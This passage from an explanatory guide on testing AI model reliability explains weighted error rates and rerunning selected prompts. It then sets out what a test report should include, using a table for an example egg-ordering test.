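0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 0.3%

That is about 30 wrong orders out of 10,000, or 0.3%. An unweighted test with equal numbers of photographs and typed orders would give an error rate of about 2%, almost seven times the real rate.

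A tester who searches for failures should also rerun the chosen questions and count only the new runs. A prompt with a 1% error rate may fail once in four runs by chance. If the original four runs counted, its measured error rate would be 25%.

### What to report

A report should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* is a good example because it includes the general test settings, the prompt templates, the rules for extracting answers and the instructions for models that act as judges. A report on a reliability test also needs to cover repeated runs, families and rare errors. The right-hand column shows how a report on the egg test might look.

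| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Tasks and their source | 5,000 typed orders drawn at random from one month, plus 150 families of four prompts |
| Error limit, set in advance | Fewer than 0.1% of orders wrong |
| Answer key | Calculated by a program; two people checked every disagreement and 300 other answers |
| Model and settings | Exact version, test dates, reasoning effort, temperature, system prompt, length limit, no tools |
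| Grading | Number of boxes in any format; blank replies count as wrong |
| Runs | One per order; eight per family prompt |
| Main result | One wrong order in 5,000; upper 95% bound about 0.095% |
| Family results | pass@1, pass@4, pass^4 and family pass^4, with intervals from resampling families |
| Public and private questions | Number of each, with separate scores |
| Exclusions | Every dropped question or failed request, with the reason |

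The report should also include the number of correct runs for each prompt, even if the prompts are private. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* presents results this way, with a row for each of 19 models and a column for each of 1,792 questions, although only 39% of the cells contain a result. With complete data, other researchers could recalculate pass^k for any k up to the number of runs. They could also see which questions every strong model fails and ask for the answer key to be rechecked.
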